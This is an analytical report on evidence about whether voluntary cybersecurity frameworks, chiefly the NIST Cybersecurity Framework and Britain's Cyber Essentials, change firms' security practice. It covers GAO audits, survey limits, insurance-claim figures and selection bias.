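# Do voluntary cybersecurity frameworks change what firms do? Evidence and lessons for testing frontier AI

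## What a voluntary framework is and how to tell whether it works

A voluntary cybersecurity framework is a set of security practices or promises that a firm may adopt but is not legally required to. Some are long catalogues of good practice, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Others are short checklists that lead to a certificate, such as the British government's Cyber Essentials, which consists of five technical controls. A control is any safeguard, from a firewall to a rule about who may install software. Since 2023 governments have asked developers of advanced AI models for similar promises, and in 2026 the United States added a voluntary scheme for testing how well such models can break into computer systems. It is hard to establish whether any of this changes what firms do, partly because sign-ups are easier to count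 than changes in practice.

### Why governments ask and firms agree

Private companies own most critical infrastructure and decide for themselves how much to spend on protecting it, but much of the damage from a failure falls on other people. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a review of research on security controls, give this as the reason governments get involved. Requiring firms by law to do better is difficult because laws take years to pass and attackers change their methods in months. Most of the people who understand a company's systems work for that company rather than for the government. Many agencies also have no legal power over the industries they worry about, and those industries tend to resist proposals to grant it.

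An agency that relies on firms for information may also get less of it if it looks like a regulator. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a joint defence group with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, and The Washington Times (2023) reported that the agency had avoided looking like a regulator while it sought close relationships with business. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the balance between mandates and incentives as a constant source of tension between government and industry. By 2023 the White House had shifted its view of that balance. Its cybersecurity strategy credited voluntary approaches with "meaningful improvements" but blamed the lack of mandatory requirements for "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes".

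Firms join voluntary schemes for commercial and political reasons as well as to improve their security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* (2023) includes a survey of 575 current and former certificate holders. When they could give more than one reason, 51% said they wanted to reassure customers, 48% wanted better security and 46% needed the certificate for a public contract. A few mentioned their insurers. When they had to pick one main reason, 34% chose the public contract and only 18% chose their own security. Firms also have a shared motive as an industry, which a survey like this would not pick up, because a voluntary scheme that seems to be working is a good argument against a law.

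These are all respectable motives, but a firm that joins to win a contract needs the certificate and may not need the security it is meant to certify.

### Four steps from adoption to outcome

The path from a voluntary framework to a safer firm has four steps. First, the firm adopts the framework through a statement, a signature or a certificate. Second, it changes its practice by doing something it would not have done without the framework, such as patching its software faster. Third, somebody outside the firm verifies the change. Fourth, outcomes improve, with fewer breaches, insurance claims or service outages. A firm can change its practice without verification, but outsiders then have no way to tell it from a firm that only signed.

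Adoption figures can overstate or understate how many firms follow a framework's practices. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 24% of British businesses reported having controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas, while 5% held the certificate. If their answers are accurate, many uncertified firms already do roughly what the scheme requires, so certifying them would raise adoption but change little else.

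Multi-factor login shows the opposite failure, in which a measure works but a firm does not apply it everywhere. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, on top of a password. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated from Microsoft's business accounts that it cut the risk of an account being compromised by 99.22%. UnitedHealth Group, the American health company, required it company-wide (Roll Call, *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice*, 2024). But its chief executive told a Senate committee that on February 12, 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal at Change Healthcare, a subsidiary that processes medical claims and payments (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024). The portal did not have multi-factor login. Nine days later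 the criminals launched ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Bloomberg Government reported the attack under the headline *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*. UnitedHealth's rule was an internal policy rather than a public framework, but the same gap arises when a firm adopts a framework and does not follow it in practice.

Researchers who study organisations have a name for the extreme version of this. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, compare it to a house with an alarm company's sticker on the window and no alarm. Symbolic adoption means taking on a practice for appearance, without building it into daily work; substantive adoption means building it in. Most firms presumably fall somewhere between the two. The attraction of the symbolic kind is that a firm gains the approval of customers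 and regulators while it avoids the full cost and disruption of doing the thing. Outsiders struggle to tell the difference, and usually see only the consequences. (Angst and colleagues studied American hospitals, and found that security spending reduced breaches only among the substantive adopters.)

Who does the checking therefore matters. Self-attestation is a firm's own declaration that it meets a standard, with no outside check. Third-party assessment is a check by an outside body, whoever pays for it. The outside body's financial ties to the firm can still matter. Some of the officials and industry representatives whom the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology interviewed about Cyber Essentials doubted that the same body should both advise a firm and assess it.

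A lawsuit over multi-factor login shows how self-attestation can go wrong when an insurer checks the claim only after an attack. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy. According to the insurer's complaint, summarised by JD Supra (2022), the chief executive had to sign a form attesting that the company would require multi-factor login. After ransomware hit the company in May 2022, Travelers discovered that the second factor protected the firewall but not the servers, according to Browne Jacobson's *Multifactor authentication*. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the two sides agreed in August to have a court declare the policy void from the start.

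The loss of that policy is an example of a backstop, a consequence outside the framework that penalizes firms for ignoring it. Contracts, liability and the threat of legislation can also be backstops. In this case the backstop was severe, but the servers still weren't covered in time.

### Why breach counts are a poor measure

The natural test of a security scheme, whether its members suffer fewer breaches, is hard to apply because nobody knows how many breaches there are.

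Victims miss many intrusions. According to the security firm Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the intrusions the firm investigated during 2025. An outsider told them in 34% of cases, and the attacker did in the remaining 14%. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody discovered. In espionage cases, the median time from entry to discovery was 122 days, longer than the 90 days for which companies commonly keep their system logs.

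Victims report only a minority of the breaches they notice. Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) quotes the FBI director's estimate that 20% of the victims of Hive, a ransomware gang, went to law enforcement. The FBI was unusually well placed to estimate this because its agents had spent seven months inside the gang's operations. In Britain, 43% of businesses told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that they had identified a breach or attack in the past year, and 40% of those had reported the worst one to anyone outside the business. The department warns that its figures cover only what organisations could identify and were willing to disclose. The figures are also subject to sampling error, so small changes from year to year deserve caution. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026)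 found the survey clear and insightful overall but its explanation of uncertainty too complex, and recommended a plain margin of error.

Better security can also increase the number of breaches that firms record. Among large British businesses, 69% identified a breach or attack, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten staff. Large firms are probably more attractive targets, but they also have more people and tools looking for intruders, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. If a framework gets its members to monitor their networks properly, recorded breaches may well rise in its first year, and that rise would be a sign of success.

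Attackers adapt, too. Email phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks an employee into giving up access, fell from 14% to 6% of the entry routes in Mandiant's cases between 2024 and 2025. Voice phishing, which does the same by telephone, rose to 11%, and it often gets round multi-factor login. A firm could follow every item on a checklist written for email and still see no fall in its total number of incidents. Attackers may also switch from protected firms to unprotected ones. A scheme's members would then be safer, but the country as a whole would be no safer, or would gain less than a comparison of members with non-members suggests.

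Two methods partly solve the problem. Meyer and colleagues knew that reported compromises would be an undercount, so specialists reviewed a set of suspicious accounts by hand, and the researchers scaled up the result using a random sample of all accounts. Epidemiologists use the same method for drug addiction. The researchers estimated a compromise rate of 0.0079% with multi-factor login and 1.0071% without it, but few people outside Microsoft could repeat this work. The other method is to use insurance claims, since a claim normally involves a real loss and the victim has a financial reason to report it. However, fewer than half of British businesses have any cyber insurance.

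Governments have often made little effort to measure outcomes. Staff at the White House's cyber office told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, that measuring the outcomes of the 2023 strategy was not yet realistic. But GAO's *National Cyber Director Needs to Take Additional Actions* (2024) notes that the Treasury already collected figures on ransomware, with a reported value of about $886 million for 2021. GAO has the stronger argument, although the Treasury's total is imperfect because it also depends on what gets reported.

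Even with a perfect count, comparisons would suffer from a selection effect, because firms that join a scheme already differed from those that do not. A company that volunteers for a security certificate may already have had a competent IT department and a board that cared about security. If it later suffers fewer breaches, the certificate may not be the reason. The bias can also run the other way. Banks invest heavily in security and still suffer many attacks because they are lucrative targets, so a naive comparison would make security spending appear to cause attacks. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's survey of research on measuring cyber risk, shows how simple statistical relationships produce spurious results of this sort.

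### Which controls have evidence behind them

Even if a framework changes what firms do, the practices it promotes still have to reduce incidents, and the evidence on which practices do so is thinner than most checklists suggest. The most useful guide is Woods and Seymour's review of 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities. They included a study only if it used data from real systems facing real attackers, tested specific controls or procedures, and measured something that matters to the organisation as a whole. From these studies they extracted 128 variables, each with a statistical estimate of its link to security outcomes. Because the studies measured different things in different ways, Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top instead of averaging the estimates.

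Managing the attack surface came first. This means reducing the number of places where an intruder could get in, for instance by closing unused network ports or switching off unneeded services ("hardening"). The insurance broker Marsh compared its clients' questionnaire answers with their later claims. Firms that did not use hardening techniques were 5.58 times as likely to make a claim as firms that did, and no other control in the study had a ratio above 2.92. Patching speed came second. Among the insurer Coalition's policyholders, those with at least one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim.

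Multi-factor login came last of the eleven controls Marsh tested, with a ratio of 1.44, behind staff training (1.76) and email filtering (1.56). This is surprising given the 99% reduction for individual accounts. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies roll it out inconsistently, as Change Healthcare did, or that Marsh's clients face more skilled attackers. More generally, they argue that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has it. If so, a framework that records only whether a firm has each control misses most of the useful information.

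The ranking is tentative because few of the studies could test causation and none was a randomised trial. Marsh's analysis took one control at a time, so hardening may score highly partly because well-run firms are more likely to do it. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and adding dozens of security indicators explained another 3%. Researchers also study what they can see, and a scan from outside reveals open ports and old software much more readily than internal discipline. This may make the two leading controls look more effective than they are, although hardening still came first in Marsh's analysis, which used a questionnaire that covered internal measures too.

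Woods and Seymour also have a commercial link to one of their sources. Both work at Coalition, Woods alongside a post at the University of Edinburgh, and Coalition's claims report is among the 18 studies. This seems a modest worry for the main ranking, because patching did well in several other companies' data, and advice to configure systems carefully and update them promptly does not promote any company's product. It is a bigger worry for findings that rest on Coalition's data alone, such as the tripled rate of claims among firms with exposed devices from one supplier of remote-access equipment.

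Woods and Seymour go on to conclude that mandating specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk. This goes further than their evidence. They selected studies of controls, and a study of what happens when a government requires a control, or politely recommends one, is a different thing. The review is informative about the link between practice and outcome. On whether joining a framework changes practice in the first place, the evidence has to come from the schemes themselves, and for each of them that means asking:

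- Who joined, and how did they already differ from the firms that stayed out?
- What did they do afterwards that they would not have done anyway?
- Who checked, and did the checker look at the systems or only at the paperwork?
- What happened to breaches, claims or outages, allowing for the fact that firms which look harder find more?
- What did a firm lose by not joining?

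## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework: wide promotion, little measurement

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework began as a substitute for a law. In 2011 and 2012 Congress worked on bills to protect critical infrastructure from hackers but passed none of them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014) recounts. In February 2013 President Obama issued *Executive Order 13636*, which directed NIST to produce a framework of standards and good practice within a year, and the Department of Homeland Security to set up a voluntary programme to encourage its use. The order gave no agency any new power to regulate.

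The order required NIST to include guidance on measuring how well an organisation had implemented the framework. It also required government departments to report to the President every year on how far the operators at greatest risk were taking part in the programme. Five years later, auditors found that none of those departments had measured the framework's use in the industries they were responsible for.

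NIST published the first version of the framework, written for critical infrastructure, in February 2014. In December of that year, Congress wrote NIST's role into law and told GAO to audit the results. NIST revised the framework in 2018 and released the current version, 2.0, in February 2024 for organisations of every size and industry.

### What a firm does with it

The framework centres on a list of outcomes, which NIST (2024) groups under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST divides the functions into 22 categories, and each category into more specific outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of the firm's software, or deciding how much risk the firm will tolerate and telling its staff.

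A firm goes through the list and writes a "current profile", which records the outcomes it achieves and how fully. It then writes a "target profile" of the outcomes it wants and draws up a plan to close the gaps between the two. It can also rate the rigour of its risk management on a four-tier scale, from "partial" to "adaptive".

Each firm sets its own target, so there is no pass mark. NIST's reason is that organisations differ in their risks, budgets and risk tolerance. It calls the framework's outcomes "not a checklist of actions to perform". NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that it certifies nobody and has no plans to start, and that each organisation decides how to measure whether the framework works.

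This is a sensible design for a document that has to suit both a small water company and a large bank, but it makes "adoption" ambiguous. A company might write an honest profile, find that it achieves a third of the outcomes, and decide that this is acceptable. It would have used the framework much as NIST intends, and a survey would count it as an adopter alongside a company that achieves nearly all of them.

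### Three audits

Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, water and banking, and assigns each to one, or sometimes two, of nine lead agencies. GAO first reviewed these agencies' work on the framework in 2015. It found that they had promoted the framework, but that Homeland Security had no way to tell whether its own promotion was working.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, published in February 2018, examined adoption of the framework. By then 12 of the 16 sectors had guidance on how to use it, but no lead agency had measured whether companies were doing so. The sectors' industry councils had no figures either, because they generally do not collect such information from companies. A trade association and some universities had tried to count users within particular industries, but none had produced a figure for a whole sector.

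Two years later, measurement had improved slightly. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), two of the nine agencies had methods for measuring adoption, two had started work on them and five had none. GAO also interviewed 12 organisations, drawn at random from lists of framework users that it had requested from industry bodies. All 12 used the framework at least in part, and they reported benefits such as a clearer view of their risks. Because GAO sampled only from lists of users, the interviews are decent evidence that some organisations find the framework helpful but can't be used to estimate how many do.

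By the time of GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), the lead agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three of the 16 sectors, though only among certain organisations. They had taken first steps towards doing so in four sectors and none in the other nine. They identified no improvements from the framework in 11 sectors, and most could not answer when GAO asked how successful it had been overall. The table lists what the agencies had gathered on adoption in the seven sectors where they had at least taken first steps.

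| Sector | What the lead agency gathered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defence suppliers | Share of contracts with a security clause, 2020 | About 95% |
| Government facilities | Compulsory reports from federal agencies, 2018 | 71 of 96 agencies at risk or at high risk |
| Water | Assessments of utilities that asked for them, 2021 | 146 of 264 eligible utilities counted as adopters |
| Energy | Poll sent to 145 experts at 77 companies | 71% of respondents reported using the framework, most of them alongside the energy department's own model |
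| Information technology | Survey of small and medium-sized firms, 2019 | 63 of the 100 firms that replied used it |
| Transport | Survey distributed through industry leaders, 2021 | 857 replies, with analysis unfinished |
| Food and agriculture | Request to about 350 representatives | Too few replies to use |

The figures for defence and government facilities do not measure voluntary adoption. The defence department counted contracts with a clause that requires suppliers to follow NIST SP 800-171, a separate set of security requirements that the department has matched to the framework. A 2017 executive order made the framework mandatory for federal agencies. Water was therefore the only sector in which an agency had determined adoption among organisations free to refuse.

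Companies that have never heard of the framework are unlikely to answer surveys about it, so the 63% figure for information technology is probably too high. GAO reports how many firms replied but not how many received the survey, so readers cannot calculate a response rate from the audit. Many of the firms also placed themselves in other sectors that Homeland Security leads. None of those sectors had more than 40 respondents, although each contains thousands of businesses.

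Agencies that asked about benefits as well as use got lukewarm answers. Of 57 members of the energy sector who replied to questions about the framework, 12 reported improvements in basic security practices, 11 in managing cyber risk and seven in responding to incidents. Even among those who chose to reply, at most about one in five reported any given improvement.

### Why the agencies measured so little

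Eight of the nine agencies told GAO that the framework's voluntary nature was an obstacle, since companies had no duty or particular reason to report improvements. Five agencies said it was difficult to isolate the framework's effect. Energy officials gave the example of a company that installs a security tool in line with the framework and later finds that the tool has stopped an attack. The company cannot tell whether to credit the tool or the framework. Smaller numbers of agencies mentioned the lack of precise measures, the lack of a central place to report results, and organisations that had barely begun to think about security.

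The Treasury had no authority to make banks answer questions about the framework, and its officials thought banks were unlikely to adopt it unless their regulators required them to.

GAO accepted that measurement was difficult but said the agencies could do more, which seems right. A lack of legal power may explain why few firms would answer a survey, but it is a weaker explanation for not sending one, and for nine sectors the agencies had not tried to find out. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which leads on water, was the only agency not among the eight. Its officials also complained that they could not compel utilities to share information, but they had offered the utilities something in return for sharing it.

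By June 2026, GAO had closed eight of the ten recommendations from its 2020 audit as implemented, leaving open those to the energy department and the Treasury. But a closed recommendation does not always mean that an agency has measured improvement. GAO closed the agriculture department's because the department had tried to do so. The department had sent out several requests for information and concluded, as of January 2025, that the extent of any improvement was unknown, partly because companies were unwilling to share what they knew.

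The health department earned its closure partly with a 2023 report that drew on a third-party survey of hospitals. The hospitals that responded had adopted 70.7% of the framework on average. This is more informative than a count of adopters because it measures how much of the framework hospitals put in place, but it covers only those that replied, at one point in time, so it cannot show improvement. The defence department reported that suppliers that went through its cyber resilience analysis more than once improved the relevant practices by an average of 42%. Those suppliers chose to repeat the analysis, so this figure also has a selection problem.

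The energy department told GAO in April 2026 that it relied on "qualitative and indirect indicators", but by June it had supplied no documents about them. The Treasury had not identified any steps by February 2026. In a separate audit of ransomware defences in four sectors, GAO again recommended that agencies determine how far firms had adopted recommended security practices.

### The water utilities

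The most encouraging figure in the audits comes from the EPA's work with water utilities. The agency offered them technical assessments based on the framework, assistance and an action plan. By October 2021, 146 utilities had completed an initial assessment and two follow-ups. They reported carrying out 38% of the framework's activities at the first assessment and 50% after the last. GAO describes this rise of 12 percentage points as an increase of approximately 32%, which is relative to the starting level.

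Something probably improved at these utilities, but it is hard to say what caused it. They had asked for help, so a selection effect is likely, and they then received outside assessments and a plan. An assessor using a different but equally sensible list might have produced the same rise, and the prospect of a return visit also gave the utilities a reason to act.

The figure also has two smaller problems. The utilities reported their own activities, so part of the rise could reflect a better understanding of the questions. The figure also leaves out utilities that started the process and gave up.

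The EPA could have learned more by asking the other 118 eligible utilities the same questions twice, which would have shown how much utilities improve without assistance. It could also have assessed applicants in random order. The utilities still waiting would then have been just as motivated as those already receiving help, so any difference between the two groups would have been the effect of the help. To isolate the effect of the framework itself, the EPA would have needed another group that received only the document. That group would have been the most useful one to study, because many firms encounter the framework as a free document, with no visit.

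### What scans from outside can show

CISA has tried to measure adoption without relying on what firms say about themselves. In October 2022 it published its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a set of high-priority voluntary practices, each corresponding to one in the NIST framework. CISA also runs a service that scans the internet-facing systems of organisations that sign up. To assess adoption of the goals, CISA (2025) analysed 7,791 enrolled critical infrastructure organisations between August 2022 and August 2024. It concluded that adoption had made the most difference in healthcare, water, communications and government.

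In an earlier analysis, *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, CISA officials Radesky, Beach and Colombo reported monthly figures for nearly 3,500 organisations that had enrolled before April 2022. They counted "known exploited vulnerabilities", software flaws that attackers have already used somewhere. The average organisation had 0.58 of these in April 2022, 0.49 in October, when CISA published the goals, and 0.30 the following June.

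The number was therefore falling before the goals existed. It fell faster afterwards, by roughly 6% a month compared with 3% before, which is the best evidence in their data that the goals had some effect. But the analysis has no comparison group of organisations outside the service, and firms everywhere may have been patching faster that winter. Scanning also seems to change behaviour by itself. Newly enrolled organisations reduced their exposure by an average of 20% within three months, and a firm with a list of its flaws has good reason to fix them whether or not it has read CISA's goals.

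Homeland Security nevertheless gave GAO the decline between April 2022 and June 2023 as evidence of improvement linked to the framework, and GAO closed its recommendation partly on that basis. Based on the figures that Radesky and colleagues published, about a third of the decline preceded the goals.

Their second measure, based on the goal of keeping easily exploited services off the public internet, barely changed. Remote desktop lets a user control a computer from elsewhere, and ransomware gangs often break in through it. The share of organisations exposing it was 9.3% before the goals and 9.2% after. For an old file-transfer service the share fell from 20.0% to 18.8%, and for one file-sharing service it rose slightly. This is disappointing because reducing the attack surface had the strongest link to security outcomes of the measures in Woods and Seymour's review. Installing a patch may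 be easier than switching off a service that somebody in the company uses.

Scans still improve on surveys because they can cover thousands of organisations every month without relying on what those organisations report about themselves. But they detect only systems that face the internet, and CISA's scans cover only organisations that volunteered. A scan cannot show whether a company has trained its staff, tested its backups or rehearsed its response to an attack, and these practices make up much of the NIST framework. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) added a component on governance to match the framework's current version. That may well be good advice, but nobody outside a company can check whether it is followed.

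### The case for the framework

The framework's defenders can fairly reply that counting adopters misses much of its purpose. NIST presents it as a common language that executives and engineers can use to discuss what the company is protecting and where the gaps are, and that customers can use to tell suppliers what they expect. Officials responsible for government facilities made a similar point to GAO. A common language can be useful without setting a standard that firms must meet, and a survey would probably miss benefits spread across many conversations and contracts. This argument is plausible, but it is also nearly impossible to disprove.

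A second argument is that the framework has more effect when other organisations build it into their own rules. NIST notes that some companies require its use within their supply chains. In finance, the industry's council has written a version that maps the framework to existing regulations and has pressed regulators to recognise it. If the Treasury's officials are right that banks concentrate on what regulators require, recognition would increase adoption more than further promotion would. Regulators can also impose mandatory requirements, as the government did for pipelines after the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021.

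Some states have "safe harbour" laws, which give firms a legal benefit for using the framework without making it compulsory. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence against certain lawsuits over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A 2021 Connecticut law shields such companies from punitive damages.

Contracts, regulators and safe-harbour laws all give firms reasons to follow the framework, but they also make it harder to tell how much the framework itself changes what firms do. If a supplier improves its security because a large customer insists on the framework, the supplier is acting to keep the contract, and NIST's contribution is to save the customer from writing its own standard. Under safe-harbour laws, a court examines a company's programme only after a breach, and because NIST set no pass mark,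 the two sides can argue about what counts as reasonable conformity. A company preparing for that argument has a reason to concentrate on its paperwork, because that is easier to improve than its security.

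## Cyber Essentials: certified firms and their insurance claims

Unlike the NIST framework, Britain's Cyber Essentials certifies firms that meet its requirements, so the government knows exactly which firms have joined. Many certified firms also receive the same insurance policy, which makes it possible to compare their losses with those of other firms. Ministers now cite a figure from one such comparison, that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim, but it is much weaker evidence than it sounds.

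### Five controls and two levels of checking

The scheme grew out of investigations by the British intelligence agency GCHQ into attacks on several large organisations. According to *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), by Anne W of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the attackers were capable but their techniques were not cutting-edge, and one or more of five controls would have stopped them. The government launched a certificate based on those controls in June 2014:

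- **Firewalls** let only necessary network services face the internet.
- **Secure configuration** means setting up computers so that they run only what they need.
- **User access control** limits accounts to authorised people, and each account to what its owner needs.
- **Malware protection** stops malicious or untrusted software from running.
- **Security update management** means fixing known flaws promptly, within 14 days of release for serious ones.

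The list of controls is deliberately short. NCSC's 2025 brochure *Cyber Essentials* explains that outside experts suggested many more, but each addition would have made the scheme harder and more expensive for firms. The scheme is designed to stop people who attack over the internet with publicly known tools, and it does not claim to stop a determined attacker who has singled out one company.

At the basic level, a firm answers an online questionnaire, a board member signs it, and one of about 380 licensed companies reviews the answers. This "verified self-assessment" is stricter than self-attestation, but the reviewer does not test the firm's systems. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests a sample of the systems. Both certificates last a year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in 2023 that certification cost an average of £4,941, including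 any new equipment and consultants.

In return, a firm can bid for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain IT services. If its turnover is under £20 million, it can also get free cyber insurance from AIG, according to *Cyber Liability Insurance* by IASME, the company that has run the scheme for the NCSC since 2020.

The NCSC's brochure presents the scheme's 1.1% failure rate as good news. The low rate may be good news if firms fix their problems before they apply, but it could also mean that the questionnaire detects few problems. In the department's 2023 survey of the licensed companies, 36% were not confident that they and their competitors applied the scheme consistently.

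When an assessor finds missing updates during the stricter Plus test, the firm can install them and try again. IASME's *Important Update* (2026) reports that a small number of firms installed them only on the devices in the assessor's sample, passed, and left their other machines as they were. This is a clear case of symbolic adoption. Since late April 2026, the assessor has had to test a new random sample as well as the original one, and a firm that fails twice also loses its basic certificate. Firms also now fail automatically if they have not turned on multi-factor login for a cloud service that offers it, or if they install serious updates late.

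These changes are sensible, and IASME deserves credit for auditing its own scheme and publishing the findings. But the insurance figures all date from before the changes, when a certificate gave less assurance that the controls were in place.

### Who joins

Certification has grown steadily, from about 500 certificates a month in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024. By then 31,294 organisations were certified. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* (2024) put uptake at under 1% of the more than five million eligible organisations. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, told the publication that with so few members it was hard to know whether the scheme was value for money.

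The department publishes the official counts every quarter as *Cyber Essentials management information*. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), by a security company that supports the scheme, reproduces the latest release. Firms earned 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, up 19.6% on the year before, and 15,185 of those went on to Plus. CyberSmart also points out that most of Britain's businesses have no employees at all. It compared the certificates with the number of businesses that do:

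| Size of business | Certificates, year to June 2026 | As a share of businesses that size |
|---|---|---|
| Large (250 or more employees) | 4,302 | 51.6% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 9,151 | 23.8% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 16,237 | 7.4% |
| Micro (under 10) | 16,555 | 1.4% |
| All with employees | 46,245 | 3.3% |

The shares are rough because one organisation can hold several certificates, but a large employer is more than thirty times as likely as a micro firm to be certified. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified businesses is therefore partly a comparison of large and small firms.

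Firms give a reason each time they apply. In the year to June 2026, about 40% wanted to give their customers confidence, 30% wanted better security, and 29% had to certify because of a contract, a regulator, an insurer or a grant. Government contracts accounted for only 11%, slightly less than commercial contracts. In the department's 2023 survey, by contrast, a third of firms named a public contract as their main reason. The survey asked why firms had first joined, while the official counts include every renewal, which may explain some of the difference. CyberSmart warns that its voluntary share is probably too high, because firms that certify to reassure customers may be under much the same pressure as firms whose contracts require it.

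Selection continues after firms join. CyberSmart estimates that 85% to 90% of certificates are renewed. The 2023 survey reached only 47 lapsed members, and the most common reason they gave for leaving, cited by 28%, was difficulty keeping up with changes to the controls. If that is typical, the firms that struggle most with their security tend to drop out, and the remaining members look better on average even if none of them has improved.

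### What the 2024 evaluation measured

The government's main study of the scheme's effects is Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). The researchers surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified, and interviewed 33 of the first group at length. They did not examine whether certified firms suffered fewer successful attacks, because attacks are infrequent and firms are reluctant to disclose them.

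The researchers considered surveying firms before certification and again at least a year later, but compared members with non-members instead, partly because it was quicker. IASME and the licensed companies passed the survey link to members, so nobody knows how many received it. Firms on good terms with their assessor may have been more likely to reply. To reach non-members, the researchers telephoned 8,845 organisations and got 491 interviews, a response rate of 6%. They weighted this group to resemble the members in size and location, but could not match the two groups in more detail.

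Most of the headline findings are opinions. Among members, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, 85% said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks, and 91% said it had made them more confident of being protected. On practice, 76% reported taking security measures beyond the five controls and 15% said they required their suppliers to certify, but nobody inspected firms' systems to confirm these answers.

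The researchers asked members how fully they would have put each control in place if they had never certified, on a scale from 1 to 10. Average answers ranged from 8.4 for updates, configuration and user access to 9.2 for firewalls. Taken literally, these answers imply that the scheme changed very little. Pye Tait suggests that members may already have been security-minded, or may overestimate what they would have done unprompted.

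The interviews give a different impression from the ratings. About half of the interviewees said certification had exposed weaknesses they had not known about. One small business had never thought about the open ports on its network. A large one had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their working lives, and its interviewee said nobody would have been monitoring them without the scheme. These accounts are more persuasive than the ratings because they describe specific faults. They are also compatible with the ratings, since a firm that would have had a firewall anyway can still learn from an assessor that the firewall has a flaw. The scheme's main effect on practice may be to make firms complete security work they had already started.

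The comparison with non-members is less helpful. Members were more worried about a successful attack, at 5.8 out of 10 against 3.7, and Pye Tait takes this as a sign that they are better informed. But worried firms are also more likely to seek a certificate. The groups were almost level on whether senior managers understood the risks, at 95% and 94%, and Pye Tait suggests that the non-members may be overconfident. That may be true, but if a gap between the groups counts in the scheme's favour and the absence of a gap is explained by non-members' overconfidence, hardly any survey result could have counted against the scheme.

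### Where the 92% comes from

On the day the evaluation came out, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, gave a speech to mark the scheme's tenth anniversary. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* (2024), Clark said the government had always believed that the scheme worked, but "we can now prove that it does". The first evidence she cited was the 92% figure, which did not come from the evaluation.

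The figure had appeared the month before in IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024). Anne W's post, published three weeks after the speech, attributes it to the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. The figure therefore comes from the scheme's own insurer and was published by the company that runs the scheme and the agency that owns it. It may still be right, but the post, the speech, IASME's notice and the NCSC's brochure all omit the number of policies and claims, the dates and the method.

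Earlier figures were lower. NCSC (2022) reported 60% fewer claims among certified small and medium-sized firms. A year later the agency reported 80% fewer, based on claims from 2022. Pye Tait's summary of the 80% figure has the clearest available description of the comparison, which is between certified organisations and organisations that "have the same insurance policy" but no certificate.

If the three figures measure the same thing, certified firms' claim rate fell from 40% of the other group's rate to 8% within about two years. The five controls stayed the same throughout, so a fivefold improvement in their effect is hard to believe. More likely, the insurer changed the comparison, or the number of claims is small enough for the percentage to swing from year to year.

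The published sources also leave open whether certified firms are comparable to uncertified firms with "the same insurance policy". Certified firms get the policy free, so uncertified firms have presumably paid for it. They may have bought it because they expected trouble, and they know they are insured. A certified firm that got free cover by ticking a box on its application might forget about it, or might claim on a bigger policy it holds elsewhere. Any of these differences could make certified firms claim less often than uncertified ones, even if certification made no firm safer.

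The official wording leaves out this uncertainty. The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, attributes the lower claims to organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place", although the insurer can presumably see only the certificate. In December 2025 a member of parliament asked how many of the organisations that had reported cyber incidents were certified beforehand. The minister, Narayan (2025), replied that the government did not hold that information, and cited the 92% as grounds for confidence. The following month Narayan (2026) described the scheme as "shown to reduce the likelihood of a cyber insurance claim by 92%", which treats a difference between two groups of policyholders as an effect of the certificate.

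### How much could selection explain?

An example with invented numbers shows how a large gap can arise when certification does nothing at all. Suppose there are two kinds of firm. Careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim in any year and careless firms have a 6% chance, and a certificate changes neither. Careful firms are keener to certify, so they make up 90% of certified firms but only 20% of the rest. The claim rates are then:

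- certified firms: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%
- uncertified firms: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5%

Certified firms claim 70% less often, and a minister could truthfully announce it. The certificate has merely identified the firms that were careful already.

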